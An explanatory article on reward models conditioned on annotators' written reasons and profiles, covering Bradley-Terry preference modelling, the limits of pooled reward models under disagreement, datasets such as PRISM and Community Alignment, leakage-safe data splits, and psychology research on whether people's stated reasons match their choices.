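# Reward models conditioned on annotators' written reasons and profiles

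## Why one reward model cannot fit annotators who disagree

A reward model is a statistical model that predicts which of two AI responses a person will prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people like the response. Companies that build AI assistants train a reward model on human judgments and then adjust the assistant until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

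RLHF usually uses one reward model for everybody. But people who compare AI responses often disagree, and a single score per response cannot match both sides of a disagreement. Researchers have therefore tried giving the reward model information about the person whose choice it is predicting, such as the reasons the person gave for earlier choices or a short profile of what they value in a response. One model can then make different predictions for different people.

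### From choices to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses, A and B, to the same prompt x, and a label that records which one an annotator (a person who compares or rates responses) preferred. Most reward models turn such labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's 1929 work on playing strengths in tournaments, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. In a reward model the players are responses:

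P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function. The predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and 90% when it is 2.2 higher. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

Training adjusts the scores to minimize log loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a confident mistake has a much higher loss. If a share p of annotators chooses A, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the model gives A a probability of p.

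A pooled model learns from everyone's labels without any information about who gave them. The formula leaves room for noise, but a pooled model has to treat every disagreement between annotators as noise around one shared score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context": it affects the label, and the model never receives it. A user-conditioned reward model receives it as a further input z:

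P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

The representation z can take many forms, including text. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a vector computed from a few of the person's choices. The formula now fixes only the differences between one person's scores. As Poddar and colleagues point out, the scale of the scores can then differ widely between users, which causes problems when one assistant trains on many people's scores.

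### Seventy people who like short answers and thirty who like long ones

Suppose that 100 annotators compare a short and a long answer to the same question. Seventy favour short answers and thirty favour long ones, and each picks the kind they favour 90% of the time. The short answer then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 of the choices, and a pooled model can do no better than predict that probability for every annotator. The score gap between the two answers is then ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. The model's loss is 0.641 nats, and it identifies the preferred answer 66% of the time.

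If the model also receives each person's taste as input, the gap becomes 2.2 in favour of the short answer for the seventy and 2.2 in favour of the long answer for the thirty. Accuracy rises to 90% and the loss falls to 0.325. The remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency, which no information about taste can remove.

The pooled model is right about the seventy 90% of the time but about the thirty only 10% of the time, which is far worse than chance. More annotators or a larger network would not change this, since the input is the same for both groups. An accurate overall average can also hide such errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equal groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the overall 50% exactly.

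With only two answers, the pooled model gets the population's overall split right, but with three it can get even that wrong. Suppose there is also a medium-length answer, and the seventy prefer short to medium and medium to long with 90% probability each, while the thirty do the reverse. In the pooled data, short beats medium and medium beats long 66% of the time each. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits both figures must add the two score gaps, so it predicts that short beats long 79% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, no single Bradley-Terry model can represent a mixture of different ones.

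Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on evenly sampled pairs, a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to an alternative. This ranking ignores how much each preference matters to the people who hold it. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content, even though the low-income students lose much more than the other customers gain.

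Shirali and colleagues show that the same rule can favour mediocre answers. In their hypothetical example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the last third mildly prefer medium length. The medium summary ranks first because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, although its average reward across users is the lowest of the three. The ranking can also depend on which responses the developers sampled. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the target of such training as a "mythical" representative user.

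The 90% in the example is probably too high. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 68% of the time, or 74% where their first preference had been strong. If the two choices are independent, someone who picks their favourite 90% of the time would choose the same side 82% of the time, while a figure of 68% implies picking the favourite only about 80% of the time. At that level, the pooled model reaches 62% accuracy and the user-conditioned model 80%, so the gain in accuracy shrinks from 24 points to 18, and the gain in log loss falls by almost half. Ten people are a very small sample, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a similar result, in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

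### What annotators disagree about

A user-conditioned model can help only if disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) is an influential study of why annotators disagree. It used MultiPref, which has 10,000 response pairs judged by four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs judged by three to five annotators each. Leaving aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Strong preferences in opposite directions were rarer, at 11% and 15%.

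The researchers read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. They then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
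| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
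| Errors | Mistakes and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Length ranks first in both datasets, so the 70/30 example is plausible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt contribute to over 75% of cases. The evidence for this is suggestive rather than firm. The labellers who assigned the causes agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they worked from the responses alone, because nobody had asked the annotators for their reasons.

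Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps of a pooled reward model did not show which pairs divided people, even when the model was trained on every individual label. In theory, such a model should give divisive pairs small gaps. The tests used reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. Training on all labels instead of majority votes did make the models less confident. On MultiPref pairs that people agreed about, the average probability for the preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But as a detector of disputed pairs, the size of the gap scored 0.438, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each score did better, at 0.615. Developers can use such a model to predict that people will disagree about a response, but not which people will take which side.

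Some disagreement reflects no stable preference that a reward model could learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators sometimes answer without having any preference, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. In their experiments, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators can also disagree because they consistently interpret the question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues would rather fix the question than personalise the model. But for predicting an annotator's ratings, a consistent interpretation is as useful as a consistent preference, and a written reason may be the easiest way to discover that interpretation.

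### Where text about a person comes from

A person's earlier choices already provide much of the information a reward model needs. In the 70/30 example, predicting that people will choose the same kind of answer as last time raises accuracy from 66% to 82%. But real responses differ in many ways at once. If the shorter answer also had no bullet points and included a warning, the label doesn't show which difference determined the choice, but a remark such as "I didn't want to scroll" does. This is the main argument for collecting text, though its strength depends on who wrote the text and what they wrote about.

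A *stated reason* is what an annotator writes or reports about why they made a particular choice. A *stated priority* is what someone says they want from an AI in general. PRISM, a public dataset of rated conversations, has both. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that participants first rated statements that began "It is important that an AI language model...", and after each conversation rated others that began "I chose this response...". Both sets of ratings are numerical. PRISM also includes free text about each conversation, called *open feedback*, with a median length of 25 words, but a system can use PRISM without this text.

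An *inferred reason* is a language model's explanation of a person's choice. The model works out a plausible motive from the responses and the label, but the person may never have had that motive. Language models can also write profiles. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) prompts a language model to turn a person's past ratings into a short description of their values, which keeps at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings. The description may be easier to read and to apply to new cases than the ratings, but everything in it that is specific to the person comes from those ratings.

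Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had their own ChatGPT accounts write a profile from past sessions, and could then edit it and add recent events in their own words. None of this text explains why a participant chose one response over another. A reward model trained with it identified the preferred response in 72.8% of held-out pairs from people absent from its training data. Off-the-shelf reward models given the same kind of text as input averaged 58.8%, which suggests that supplying the text achieves little without also training the model on people's choices between responses.

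### Reasons as input and reasons as training target

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) distinguishes between explanations that a model receives as input and explanations that it learns to produce as a target. A user-conditioned reward model receives reasons as input, as part of z, and they describe the person. Reasons used as targets explain the labels used to train a model that everyone shares. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses inferred reasons as targets, adding a term to the preference loss that trains the language model to write the explanation for each label. This may help a shared model learn from fewer pairs, but the model still has no information about who is asking, so its accuracy in the 70/30 example would still stop at 66%.

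People's explanations tend to give away their choices, as Hase and Bansal warn. A reward model that reads "I chose the first one because it was shorter" does not have to predict the preference. Its accuracy would be high, but would not show how well it predicts a new user's choices, because it has to make those predictions before the user explains anything. The reasons in z therefore have to come from the same person's other choices, and a dataset is useful here only if it links each person's reasons and choices across several conversations.

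## Datasets that record people's reasons, and how to prepare them

PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer and larger dataset, both meet this condition. PRISM participants wrote about AI in general and about whole conversations, usually only a handful of times each, while Community Alignment annotators wrote about single choices, often many times. Before training on either dataset, developers have to turn the ratings or choices into preference pairs and make sure that the text they give the reward model does not reveal the answers the model is supposed to predict.

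### What PRISM participants wrote and rated

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 727 came from UK and US samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they recruited mostly country by country and spread the participant places across world regions. After a survey, 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses. A participant ID links every rating to everything else the same person wrote.

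The survey came first, so participants completed it before they saw any of the responses they would later rate. It has three fields that could inform a reward model, which the codebook lists in this order:

1. Priority sliders. Participants marked how far they agreed with eight statements about what is important in an AI language model. The software stored each answer as a number from 0 to 100 without showing it.
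2. A self-description. Participants wrote two to five sentences about their values, beliefs and principles in life. The median length is 40 words.
3. Wishes for an AI. Participants imagined instructing an AI how to behave, and wrote down what they wanted and did not want from it. The median length is again 40 words.

The sliders and the wishes are stated priorities. The sliders for helpfulness, factual accuracy and good writing barely distinguish participants, because almost everybody put them near the top (the means are between 87 and 89). Answers varied much more on whether an AI should reflect the participant's own values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. None of the eight sliders covers length, the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, so a participant who wanted short answers could only say so in free text. The self-description is not about AI,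 so a model has to extrapolate from a phrase like "hard work" to what the participant wants in a recipe or a cover letter.

Kirk and colleagues then asked for six conversations from each participant: two on any subject, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial. Three further fields come from each conversation:

4. Ratings. The participant wrote an opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and at every later turn the participant rated two responses from that model.
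5. Reason ratings. After the conversation, the participant rated how important seven attributes, such as good writing, had been in choosing the top response to the opening prompt.
6. Open feedback. The participant commented on the conversation as a whole, including what was good or bad about it, what was missing and what an ideal interaction would have looked like.

The reason ratings record participants' stated reasons as numbers, but they cover only reasons the researchers had thought of. In the open feedback, participants could give any reason, but they could also leave their choice unexplained, for example by praising a conversation without comparing any responses. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models for their writing, and judged that all 100 samples they read were written by people.

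PRISM's main weakness for personalisation is that it has little data on each person. The median participant held six conversations and, at a typical 25 words of feedback per conversation, wrote about 150 words of feedback in total. Participants also chose their own subjects, and 7,811 of the 8,011 opening prompts are unique. If one participant prefers cautious answers about abortion and another prefers blunt answers about football, the data cannot show whether they would disagree about the same response. Some participants did ask the same question. Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists, and they report that people's preferences still differ when the context is the same.

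### Explanations of single choices in Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, collected during 2025. (*Diverging Preferences* is by a different group.) At each turn, an annotator saw four responses and picked one. For 44% of the comparisons, the annotator also explained the choice in writing. One wrote "I preferred Response D for its measured advice" and praised the response for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

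This is fully a stated reason because it explains, in the person's own words, one choice among four known responses. Researchers can look at the three rejected responses to see what "measured" meant to this annotator. They can rarely do this with PRISM's open feedback, because a comment on a conversation of several turns may refer to any turn.

The choices that people explained are not a random sample of all their choices. Annotators had to explain every choice during a training phase of ten conversations, and 28% of annotations after that. If the 44% includes the training phase, as seems likely, a large share of the explanations come from people's first conversations, when they were still learning the task. Annotators also knew that auditors might grade their explanations, and Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. This scrutiny probably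 made the explanations more thorough, but may also have made them more elaborate than the thinking behind the choices. All annotators wrote their explanations in English, although 66% of the comparisons are in other languages.

The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, versus 6 and 19 in PRISM. A developer can therefore learn about a person from many conversations and still have several left for testing. The developer can also measure how accuracy grows as the model receives more reasons from the same person, which is hard to do with six conversations.

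For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Researchers can use these prompts to separate differences between people from differences between topics, and to work out how much a user-conditioned model could gain over a pooled one. For example, if six of ten annotators pick response D, a pooled model that predicts D for everyone is right about six of them, so a user-conditioned model could be right about at most four more.

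The responses also differ more than in most datasets. An annotator's choices reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant respect. Developers usually sample each response independently, but Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". They tested this method on 60 everyday prompts by checking whether a set of four responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion and family ties. With independent sampling, 15% of sets did, on average across models, compared with 60% with the joint prompt.

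They then tested whether PRISM's responses vary enough for a model to learn such preferences. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the more traditional response as preferred. After training on PRISM's original responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with its untrained version, where 50% means no change. After training on jointly written responses to the same prompts, the figure was 81%. This experiment used artificial labels on broad value dimensions, so PRISM may still be useful for learning about length or tone. But the result suggests one advantage of text, because a PRISM participant who wanted a religious perspective that none of the four models offered could mention its absence in the open feedback but could not express this through ratings.

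### Wider coverage in PLURAL, other tasks in LeWiDi

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, criticise PRISM's coverage. Although its participants come from 75 countries, over 65% are white, over 40% are from the UK or the US, and highly educated people are overrepresented. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the same skew. Agarwal and colleagues add that Community Alignment covers only three non-Western countries, but at most two of its five countries, Brazil and India, could count as non-Western. They also object that both datasets mix people's values with their reactions to generic assistant responses.

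PLURAL starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The released version covers 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. A language model read each respondent's demographic details and survey answers, then invented a prompt, a response that fits the answers and a response that conflicts with them. A second step rewrote both responses at greater length in the style of an AI assistant. The result is about 500,000 preference pairs.

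The respondents never saw any of these prompts or responses. PLURAL contains people's general statements about life and a language model's guesses about what follows from them, but no human choices between responses and no human reasons for those choices. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the conversion preserves much of the information about respondents' countries. In a test with five countries, a classifier identified a respondent's country from the generated pairs 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% by chance. They also found that respondents within a country differ about as much in the generated pairs as in the survey. But a user-conditioned reward model that does well on PLURAL may only have learned how language models translate survey answers into preferences. PLURAL can help broaden training data, but testing whether reasons predict choices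 requires data from people who gave both.

Researchers who study disagreement outside of AI assistants have collected explanations too. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition called Learning With Disagreements, in which one of the tasks was to predict the labels of individual annotators. It used four datasets, and only two of them include annotators' explanations:

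- In the paraphrase dataset, annotators rated how far two questions mean the same thing, from −5 to 5. The questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" received −1, −3, 5 and 4.
- In VariErr NLI, annotators decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The sarcasm and irony datasets have hundreds of annotators each but no explanations. The two datasets with explanations have 500 items and only four annotators each. That is enough material on each person to study whether their past explanations help predict their next label, but four people are too few to show whether a method works for a new person. None of the labels are preferences between AI responses.

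### Turning ratings into pairs

If a PRISM participant rates four responses 90, 70, 68 and 20, comparing each response with every other gives six pairs, with gaps of 20, 22, 70, 2, 50 and 48 points. The higher-rated response in each pair is treated as the preferred one. When a model failed to answer in time, the participant saw fewer responses, and three ratings give only three pairs.

The gap of 2 points is hardly evidence of a preference, because the participant could not see the numbers and probably meant to rate the two responses about equally. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked the models in PRISM. The same threshold removes the pair rated 70 and 68 and leaves five pairs. A higher threshold gives fewer but cleaner labels. It removes more pairs from later turns, where both responses come from the same model and the ratings are closer together. It also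 makes the test easier for every reward model, so accuracies from studies with different thresholds are not comparable.

A fixed threshold treats people unequally, because a 5-point difference means more from someone who only uses the range from 60 to 80 than from someone who uses the whole slider. Developers can correct for this by dividing each person's ratings by the spread of that person's ratings, calculated without the test conversations. Ratings of exactly 50 are also suspect, because the slider starts there and the participant may not have moved it.

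The six pairs are not independent. The gap between 90 and 68, for example, is the sum of the gaps between 90 and 70 and between 70 and 68. If the participant accidentally gave the top response 60 instead of 90, two labels would flip. Developers can give each of the six pairs a weight of one sixth, so that an opening prompt does not count six times as much as a later turn with a single pair. Error bars should come from resampling people, because resampling individual pairs would treat them as independent and make the results look more certain than they are.

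Community Alignment needs a different conversion. If an annotator picks response D over A, B and C, that choice gives three pairs, with D preferred in each. The data don't record how the annotator would rank A, B and C among themselves.

### Splitting by conversation and by person

All pairs from a conversation have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. A random split could put the pairs rated 90 over 70 and 70 over 20 in the training data and 90 over 20 in the test set, where the model could infer the answer without any information about the person. PRISM's later turns leak even more information. The conversation always continues with the highest-rated model, so the transcript before the second turn contains the winning response from the first.

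A test on held-out conversations uses new conversations from people in the training data and shows how well the model serves existing users. A test on held-out people excludes all data about some participants from training and shows whether the model can use text about somebody new. For this second test, the developer also has to split each new person's conversations, using some for the reasons and the rest for the test pairs.

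PRISM has few conversations per person to divide between supplying reasons and testing. If four of a person's six conversations supply reasons, the other two yield at most 12 pairs from their opening turns. Even if these pairs were independent, an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of 14 points. An average over hundreds of people can still be precise, but we cannot tell which individuals the model serves badly. If an annotator had 26 conversations, 20 could supply reasons and six would remain for testing.

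The shared prompts in Community Alignment can leak information from the training data into the test data. If ten people judge the same responses and eight of them are in the training data, the model can learn which response is popular and use that to predict the other two people's choices. This inflates accuracy for both pooled and user-conditioned models. A stricter test holds out prompts as well as people. It also holds out the translations of those prompts, because professional translators translated the prepared English prompts into the other languages.

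### Keeping the answer out of the text

A person's explanation reveals the choice it explains, so it should be used only to predict their choices in other conversations. Deleting the letter from "I preferred Response D for its measured advice" doesn't hide the choice, because the model can still identify the response with the most measured advice. The remark is useful evidence in other conversations because someone who valued measured advice about children may also value it about money.

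In PRISM, the rule applies to both the reason ratings and the open feedback for a conversation. Participants wrote the feedback after the last turn and could comment on any earlier turn, so it is unsafe to use for any pair in that conversation. The survey fields are safe to use in predictions for all of a person's conversations, including the first, when no feedback exists yet.

Text written by language models can leak information in the same way. An inferred reason reveals the label because the language model was given the label when it wrote the explanation. If a profile summarises all six of a person's conversations, it contains information from the two meant for testing, even if it doesn't quote them. Developers should therefore split the data before generating any profiles. Collecting the test data later avoids the problem. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X*, for which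 530 PRISM participants came back after two years.

Ideally, a reason should inform only predictions about later conversations. A deployed system has no access to what a user will write next week, and a participant's later comments may reflect what they learned from earlier responses. PRISM includes when each conversation ended, so developers can put them in order. Using only earlier conversations leaves less text to draw on. For a participant with six conversations, the first prediction has no comments available and the last has five, with an average of 2.5. Using all the other conversations regardless of order would provide five comments every time, but it would overstate how well the system works for a recent user.

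The table lists who wrote each kind of text, when, and about what.

| Dataset and field | Who wrote it | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, priority sliders | Participant, as numbers | Before any conversation | What matters in an AI (stated priority) |
| PRISM, self-description | Participant | Before any conversation | Own values and principles in life |
| PRISM, wishes for an AI | Participant | Before any conversation | How an AI should behave (stated priority) |
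| PRISM, reason ratings | Participant, as numbers | After each conversation | Why the top opening response won (stated reason) |
| PRISM, open feedback | Participant | After each conversation | The conversation as a whole |
| Community Alignment, explanations | Annotator, in English | With the choice, for 44% of comparisons | Why one of four responses won (stated reason) |
| PLURAL, prompts and responses | Language models | After the survey | Invented scenarios that fit a respondent's survey answers |
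| LeWiDi 2025, paraphrase and VariErr NLI | Annotator | With the label | Why the label fits a pair of texts |
| LeWiDi 2025, sarcasm and irony | Nobody | – | No explanations |

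## Do people's stated reasons match what they reward?

Hiding an annotator's explanation from the model when it predicts the choice being explained prevents leaks, but the explanation can help predict other choices only if it is correct. An annotator who writes that a response was "more informative" may really have preferred it because it was longer or came first on the screen. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people are wrong about the reasons for their choices.

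### Explanations of choices that people did not make

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

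According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice look for a plausible cause instead of observing the real one, so their reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An annotator who rejects a response because it refused to help has an obvious cause to report. A response's position on the screen is not a plausible cause, so annotators' reasons won't reveal its influence. Developers have to randomise the order instead.

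If people explain their choices with common-sense theories, an outsider with the same theories could write the explanations for them. In another of the 1977 experiments, readers of an extract from a novel said that two passages had increased its emotional impact, although removing the passages made no detectable difference. People who read the extract without those passages made almost the same mistaken predictions about the passages' effect. If all reasons were like this, a reason inferred by a language model would be as good as one stated by the annotator.

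Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* that people can even explain choices they never made. Their 120 participants picked the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and at most 26% in total. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had, while others clearly described the face the participant had chosen.

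In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty annotators compared 20 pairs each. For four of these pairs, the page that asked for a justification presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One annotator chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. The justifications for unnoticed swaps were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write, so checking for effort would not filter them out.

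These annotators may not have had strong preferences, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. They also couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications. Because annotators normally explain choices they really made, the swap experiments don't measure how often ordinary reasons are wrong, but they show that a confident, detailed reason may be invented.

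### When self-reports are accurate

People's stated reasons match their choices much better when the attributes of the options are named and visible. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. Each option came with nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 in a study with movies. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

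Morris and colleagues also tested whether other people could estimate a person's weights as well as that person could. They showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. People seem to know something about their own choices that is hard to work out from the choices alone. This is a good reason to prefer stated reasons to inferred ones, although a language model might be a better observer than the people in this study.

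However, the setting was favourable because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose and had listed the attributes for them. An annotator who compares two AI responses has to work out the differences alone.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a reason can be accurate about what a person perceived even if it is wrong about what caused the perception. Readers can't observe qualities like informativeness directly, so they infer them from cues such as length or headings. Someone who writes "I chose it because it was informative" may be correctly reporting an impression without knowing that the response's length created it. That reason is still useful to a reward model that can predict which responses this person will find informative, but less useful to one that treats "informative" as a count of facts.

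### Measuring what PRISM participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues tested how well PRISM participants' statements match their ratings. They used 29,347 responses to opening prompts, rated by 1,396 people, and compared only responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Differences between topics, or between generous and strict raters, therefore cannot affect the results. Their model of a rating s for response j in conversation c is:

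s = α(c) + Σ β(k) · x(k, j) + model effect + position effect + error

Here α(c) is a constant for the conversation, x(k, j) is the amount of feature k in the response, and β(k) is the weight that people give to it. The model and position effects adjust for which language model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were proxies for attributes in PRISM's survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. The other five, including length, were properties the survey had not asked about. Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale. The weight was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and AI disclaimers. Phrases expressing caution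 made almost no difference, with a weight of 0.05.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people reward what they say they value by letting each weight vary with the person's stated priorities. The weight became β(k) + γ(k) · S, where S is the importance the person gave to the attribute relative to the others. If γ is positive, people who say they care more about an attribute also reward it more.

### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

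For the text proxies, the average γ was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so priorities did not detectably predict the weights. But most of the proxies measured participants' perceptions poorly. For instance, the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with how factual participants found a response, while length had a clearer association.

Replacing the proxies with other participants' perceptions of the 21 language models in PRISM raised the average γ to 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who put factuality first, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others had found factual. Deliberately pairing each priority with the wrong attribute lowered the average to −0.06, so the result isn't just a general preference for good models.

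Stated priorities are therefore informative, but mainly about which language models a person will like. This information doesn't help a reward model compare two responses from the same language model, which it often has to do. People's perceptions of different attributes also overlapped heavily, with an average correlation of 0.92 between attributes across the 21 models. If people found a model factual, they usually also found it helpful and creative.

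Participants' written comments about length were more informative. Chen and colleagues searched the open feedback for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail" and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, while 24% asked for longer ones. They then gave each person a score, which was the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. An increase of 1 in this score lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points (standard error 1.54). Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a weight about 3 points lower than someone who never mentioned length, a difference of more than half the average weight.

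The association remained when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, although it shrank to 3.50 points (standard error 1.05). Relative priorities on the survey's seven attributes added no detectable information about the weight on length. This difference makes sense even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about introspection, because people who ask for shorter answers only need to know that they want less text, not what caused any particular choice.

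Strangely, requests about length had no detectable association with the weight on length in the same conversation. This may be because people complain about length when all the responses are too long, so their ratings of those responses can't show that they want shorter ones.

### Reasons and perceptions

Besides the reason ratings, PRISM participants rated how well the winning response had done on each attribute. The two sets of ratings were closely related, with a standardised association of 0.55, while the association between the reason ratings and measured features, such as length, was below 0.05. Participants also distinguished between attributes. For example, if they said that creativity had mattered, they had usually found the response creative, and their ratings of its other qualities added little predictive value.

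We would expect this if reasons accurately describe perceptions, but also if people invented their reasons and ratings after choosing, because they gave both at the same time and about a response they already knew they had preferred. The annotator who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer would probably have rated it highly for accuracy too.

The reason ratings were also consistent over time. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between them, depending on the attribute. This doesn't show that the reasons were correct, since someone can consistently apply a mistaken theory.

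### Real differences that are hard to estimate

People differed in how they weighted length, refusals and several other features, and these differences persisted across conversations. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal.

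Identifying these people is much harder. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with weights estimated from the other half. The differences could still be real. Each person had so few conversations that even simulated people with real differences of the estimated size had a correlation of only 0.04 for length.

The simulated figure implies that a developer would need roughly 60 similar conversations per person to reach a reliability of 0.5 (where 1 means no measurement error). This estimate uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the amount of data. A typical Community Alignment annotator's 26 conversations would give a reliability of about 0.3. A direct request for shorter answers could save a developer much of this effort.

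### What personal information added to prediction

Chen and colleagues then tested whether any of this information improves predictions. They trained models on some participants and predicted how others would rank the responses in a held-out conversation, using those participants' survey answers or their other conversations. A pooled linear model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how much different additions changed this figure.

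| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete requests and complaints in open feedback | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Person's past liking for particular language models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Similarity of the response to the person's written wishes | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Feature weights estimated from the person's ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
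| Reason ratings | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
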